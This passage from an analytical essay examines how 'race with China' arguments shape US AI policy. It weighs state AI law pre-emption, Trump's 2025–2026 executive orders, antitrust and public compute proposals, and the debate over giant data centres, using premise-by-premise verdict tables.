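Race talk has put some questions on the political agenda and kept others off it. Officials have used it to argue for more federal research money and cheaper computing for academics. In November 2026 congressional committees were preparing to question Nvidia's executives about chip exports and possible security breaches, according to *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026). Few other arguments would have drawn such scrutiny to the world's most valuable chip designer. But the committees were asking whether Nvidia had helped China, a narrower question than whether it has too much power at home.

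Rivalry between states is also a struggle over power. When the United States and China set up rival organisations, they are competing over who will write the rules for other countries. An analyst who counts a company's influence over Congress as power should also count China's influence over its neighbours and its control over its own citizens.

Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and used to lead policy at DeepMind, tries to consider both kinds of power. Like the Action Plan, she compares AI to the space race, but she draws the opposite lesson, pointing out that diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of shared rules. The comparison supports her hope that rivals can agree on limits, though the Americans and Soviets kept competing for the moon while they agreed on rules for space.

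A critic who looks only at domestic power can misread a security measure. Vertesi and colleagues say that American industry figures tried to shut out DeepSeek because it threatened their business. That may be right, but they do not discuss whether a government might have had security reasons to be wary of a Chinese model. Anthropic's decision to release Mythos Preview only to selected partners gave the company more control over who could use a powerful tool, and it also kept the tool away from hackers. Someone who sees only the first effect might demand open access and make an attack easier.

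### Would the alternatives weaken the country?

Vertesi and colleagues call for stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and an end to loopholes that help investors hoard wealth. Other supporters of the power framing want protections for workers and public compute, meaning computing power that the state provides for universities and public bodies. Vertesi and colleagues do not ask how their measures would affect a country's position abroad, so the test applied to chip controls and safety rules is worth applying to these proposals too.

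Antitrust measures would affect the national lead by very different amounts. If regulators stop a large company from buying a start-up, the large company keeps all its chips. Splitting a company in half would halve its compute, which would set it back six months if training compute grows fourfold a year, or about three months on the Institute for Progress's figures. But if regulators split only the leading company, the national lead would shrink by no more than that company's lead over the next American one, which may be a few weeks. Splitting all the leading companies at once could erase most of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

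Breaking up AI companies could also make the race at home more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes each one less careful. More companies would also have to agree before they could slow down together. People who worry about both concentrated power and unsafe AI may therefore have to combine antitrust action with common safety rules.

Public compute would delay companies only slightly by this measure. If the government moved 5% of the compute used to train frontier models from companies to universities, the same formula implies that the companies would lose about two weeks with fourfold growth, or one week on the Institute for Progress figures. In return, the country would gain researchers who can study frontier models without working for the companies that sell them. The universities would need good security, because open laboratories are easier to steal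 from.

The effect of higher capital gains taxes is harder to judge. They would make investing in a risky AI lab less attractive, but they would also apply to shares in other American companies, so investors would have less reason to abandon AI in particular. Any effect on America's lead in AI would depend on how much money left the country or was never invested.

Protections for workers mostly apply to businesses that use AI, so they would hardly affect the lead in models. But they could slow adoption, which matters more for productivity than the lead does. Suppose AI could add $300 billion a year to American output. A levy that gave a tenth of this to people who lost their jobs would leave the total almost unchanged, as long as businesses kept adopting AI. But a rule that delayed the whole gain by six months would cost the country $150 billion. Unions and employers could also agree on how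 to introduce AI before it arrives, and workers who expect a share of the gains have less reason to resist it.

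## Two arguments worked through: state AI laws and data centres

Because Congress has passed no general AI law, states have written most of the American rules that protect workers, patients and children from AI. Opponents argue that these rules would let China win the AI race. Critics of the race framing argue that America is not racing China at all, and that the giant data centres now under construction serve only Silicon Valley. Both claims are sweeping, and each combines several premises, some much stronger than others.

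### From SB 1047 to the fight over pre-emption

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, was the first American proposal to require safety tests of powerful AI models before release, according to Transformer. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would also have required developers to be able to shut them down. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, so the veto is poor evidence that the warning about China persuaded him. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

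In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July in the 99–1 vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did much to defeat it, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) records that Congress again failed to pass a moratorium that autumn.

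President Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 11 December 2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, conflicting state laws.

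A president cannot repeal a state law. The order's task force began work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list and related steps by two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Federal pressure may still have had some effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

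Each attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws has been narrower than the last. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

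### The safety order that Trump postponed

The race argument also delayed a federal safety measure. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed banks and officials because it was so good at finding software flaws. The White House drafted an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The government would have had each model for 14 to 90 days, according to press reports cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

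Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said America was ahead of China and that he would not sign anything that might "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had campaigned against the draft the night before.

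Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change cut the longest review from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences.

The objection to the first draft had some merit, because 90 days is almost half of a lead of six and a half months, and companies might not have felt free to refuse. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the Associated Press that testing was a "reasonable idea" but could slow development a great deal (Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). But a developer could have kept training its next model while officials tested the finished one, so the lead would have shrunk by much less than 90 days. The order was also meant to help banks and power companies repair their software before hackers could attack it, which is one of the best reasons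 for wanting a lead.

The government has not settled on a policy since. In the summer, officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled.

### Would state laws let China win?

In his December order, Trump wrote of a race "for supremacy" and of dominance "across many domains", which could mean any of the four contests. Different state laws affect different contests. A law on how developers build frontier models could affect who has the best model, while a law on how hospitals use AI mostly affects adoption.

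The order makes three complaints about state laws: that companies face fifty different sets of rules, that some laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate business in other states. Only the first has much to do with speed. The other two may be good reasons to challenge a law in court, but they don't depend on competition with China.

Utah's HB 286 shows what a state law on frontier models might require. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan to protect children, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to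 sue. The bill would not have required companies to get permission before releasing a model. The White House still told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have required the same companies to have safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A leading House Republican was therefore willing to impose stricter rules on the whole country than those the White House had rejected in Utah.

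Scott Alexander's estimate implies that safety laws of this kind would shorten American developers' lead by a few days. The industry's best-known figure measures the effect on the federal budget instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

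That estimate is right only if state laws do very large economic damage. Spread over ten years, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion a year. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so output would have to be about $330 billion a year higher, or around 1% of the economy. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. Many state laws are also narrow. One in Texas makes government agencies and health care providers tell people when they are dealing with AI.

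In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri doubts that safety rules have to slow an industry down. He calls the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delay, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested new products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that regulation causes no delay, since a drug that passes review in ten months still reaches patients later than one that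 nobody reviews.

Another of his examples supports both sides. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months to assess its security. American companies' Chinese rivals are therefore regulated too, contrary to what supporters of deregulation sometimes imply. But six months is nearly the whole American lead, so the case also shows that requiring approval before release can delay companies enough to matter in a race.

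On security, Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and misinformation soon, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls. This is a strong argument for rules that would prevent these harms, like a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It is a weaker argument for a law that only makes companies publish a plan, because a company can comply by publishing a bad one.

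Large developers would gain most from blocking state laws on frontier models. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses, which is plausible for laws on how companies use AI. But few small businesses train models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so this is not a good argument against bills such as Utah's. People who rely on the protections would lose, including employees who want to report a danger.

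| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China is running the same race | Partly true | It competes in adoption, chips and military AI, but there is little evidence that it is racing to superintelligence |
| Being ahead brings large and lasting gains | Partly true | A lead helps cyber defence, but the case for permanent dominance is weak |
| Blocking state laws adds to the lead | Mostly false for frontier safety laws, unproven for laws on use | The safety laws cost days, and the estimate for adoption rests on the industry's assumptions |
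| The gains outweigh the lost protection | Not shown | Supporters have not weighed the few days gained against the harms that the laws could prevent |

The claim that state laws would let China win is therefore false for the frontier safety laws that states have debated. It would be much more plausible if a large state made developers wait several months for approval of each new model.

### Would one national standard solve the problem?

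Companies can fairly complain about conflicting laws even if those laws don't help China. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Schruers gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they need to do it. One national standard could fix this.

But a strict federal law would end the patchwork too, so Trump's demand for a "minimally burdensome" standard needs separate evidence that strict rules are too burdensome. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. The June 2026 draft offered federal rules in return, though Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

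Trahan's floor would protect people in states that want stricter rules, but companies would still face different laws in different places. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, thinks Congress could reduce that problem by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia would instead leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This division would answer the race argument almost as well as full pre-emption, because rules on frontier development are the most likely to affect the lead in models.

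### Do giant data centres serve only Silicon Valley?

An essay in Common Dreams makes the opposite argument about AI infrastructure. It argues that American companies are pursuing AGI, while Chinese developers mostly put AI into products and robots, which need less computing power. It concludes that the largest data centres are necessary only because "Silicon Valley can race itself".

Recently proposed data centres would use up to 5 gigawatts, enough for about 3.75 million American households. A 5-gigawatt site running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or around 1% of US electricity. It would cost about $100 billion, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Other projects are smaller, such as the $7 billion data centre planned on farmland in Saline, Michigan, where residents rallied against it in December 2025.

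Chinese companies want this kind of computing power too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. With servers and cooling, that many chips would draw roughly a gigawatt. None had shipped by then, but Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad, and smugglers had brought in others. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of chips even if its owner has no interest in AGI.

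The essay's claim that the Chinese government has different priorities is better supported. But the essay also says the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones, which contradicts the tests that put China about six months behind.

### What the centres add, and who pays

Compute is the largest American advantage over China, so data centres contribute to the lead, though a single site contributes little. If local campaigns cut the compute available for frontier training by a tenth, American developers would lose about four weeks if that compute grows fourfold a year, or two weeks on the Institute for Progress's figures. The loss would be smaller if companies put the chips somewhere else.

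A long national pause would matter more. If American compute stood still for a year while China's doubled, the American advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold, which would shorten the lead by about three months on the same figures. Data centres already under construction would reduce the loss, but it could still be large enough to affect cyber defence.

The economic benefits also reach beyond Silicon Valley, to builders and to everyone who uses the AI. But a town's share may be small, depending on how many permanent jobs the data centre brings and whether officials gave up tax revenue to attract it.

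The most widespread cost is probably electricity. A large new customer can push prices up if power companies cannot add supply quickly enough, but it can lower other customers' bills if it pays more than its share of the grid's fixed costs. In March 2026 AI companies signed voluntary pledges to build their own power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Keeping those pledges would ease the pressure on supply, but people living near a new gas plant would get its noise and fumes.

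### Opposition, and the claim that China is behind it

The Common Dreams essay reports that opponents of data centres defeated more than $130 billion of proposed projects in 2026, and that New York put a one-year pause on new centres. The $130 billion probably overstates the effect on computing power, because companies may build some of these projects elsewhere and might never have built others even without opposition.

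More than half of voters in the November elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter could have answered yes because they supported new data centres.

Describing AI development as a race has not taken decisions about data centres out of politics. The federal government has mostly left them to states and towns. Trump's December order told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits. The White House repeated in March that Congress should not interfere with local decisions about where to build.

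Some supporters of data centres blame China for the opposition to them. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded lobby group American Edge Project, has claimed that there is a coordinated Chinese propaganda push against them, according to Transformer. The investor Kevin O'Leary has said that China funds the movement, and Trump wrote in September of a "conspiracy" that only China was happy about. The Common Dreams essay says that O'Leary has no evidence and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. Its writers belong to the movement he accused, so their denial doesn't settle the matter either.

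To prove the accusation, someone would need records of payments, instructions to organisers or networks of fake accounts that demonstrably changed local campaigns. Trump's post contained none of these. Chinese state media may well repeat American complaints about data centres, since they already repeat criticism of the American AI industry. But that would not amount to organising protests, and residents of Saline don't need Chinese encouragement to object to a building site on nearby farmland. Even if China funded some of the opposition, regulators would still have to decide who should pay for the power lines.

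| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is not racing China | Partly true | Chinese policy does not put superintelligence first, but the two countries compete in other ways |
| Chinese companies do not need such compute | False | They buy, rent and smuggle restricted chips |
| Technology companies gain from the race story | True | They cite China when they ask for faster approval and public money |
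| The race story closes off debate about the centres | Mostly false so far | Local campaigns have stopped projects, and candidates have campaigned on the issue |
| Americans could build fewer centres without serious danger | True of single sites, doubtful for a long national pause | Losing one site costs little, but a year without new compute could cost months |

A critic can therefore make a good case against a particular data centre, or for charging its owner the full cost of its power. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that data centres serve only Silicon Valley.

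### Common errors

The same mistakes appear on both sides of these two disputes:

- Speakers switch between kinds of race. A supporter warns about Chinese superintelligence and then attacks a law on how employers use AI. A critic shows that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence and concludes that American compute has no strategic value.
- They treat a speaker's motive as a refutation. Zuckerberg's company had a commercial interest in the May order, and China may be pleased when a county rejects a data centre, but neither fact shows whether the decision was right.
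- They judge a whole category by its most extreme member. Publishing a safety plan is not like waiting six months for approval, and cancelling one data centre is not like stopping construction nationwide.
- They count proposals as if they were results. Legislatures reject most AI bills, and companies never build some of the data centres they announce.
- They confuse uniform rules with weak ones. A company may deserve a single set of rules without deserving a lenient one.
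- They take the failure of one argument as proof of the opposite. A law that costs only three days of lead may still do no good, and a data centre that adds to the lead may still be in the wrong place.
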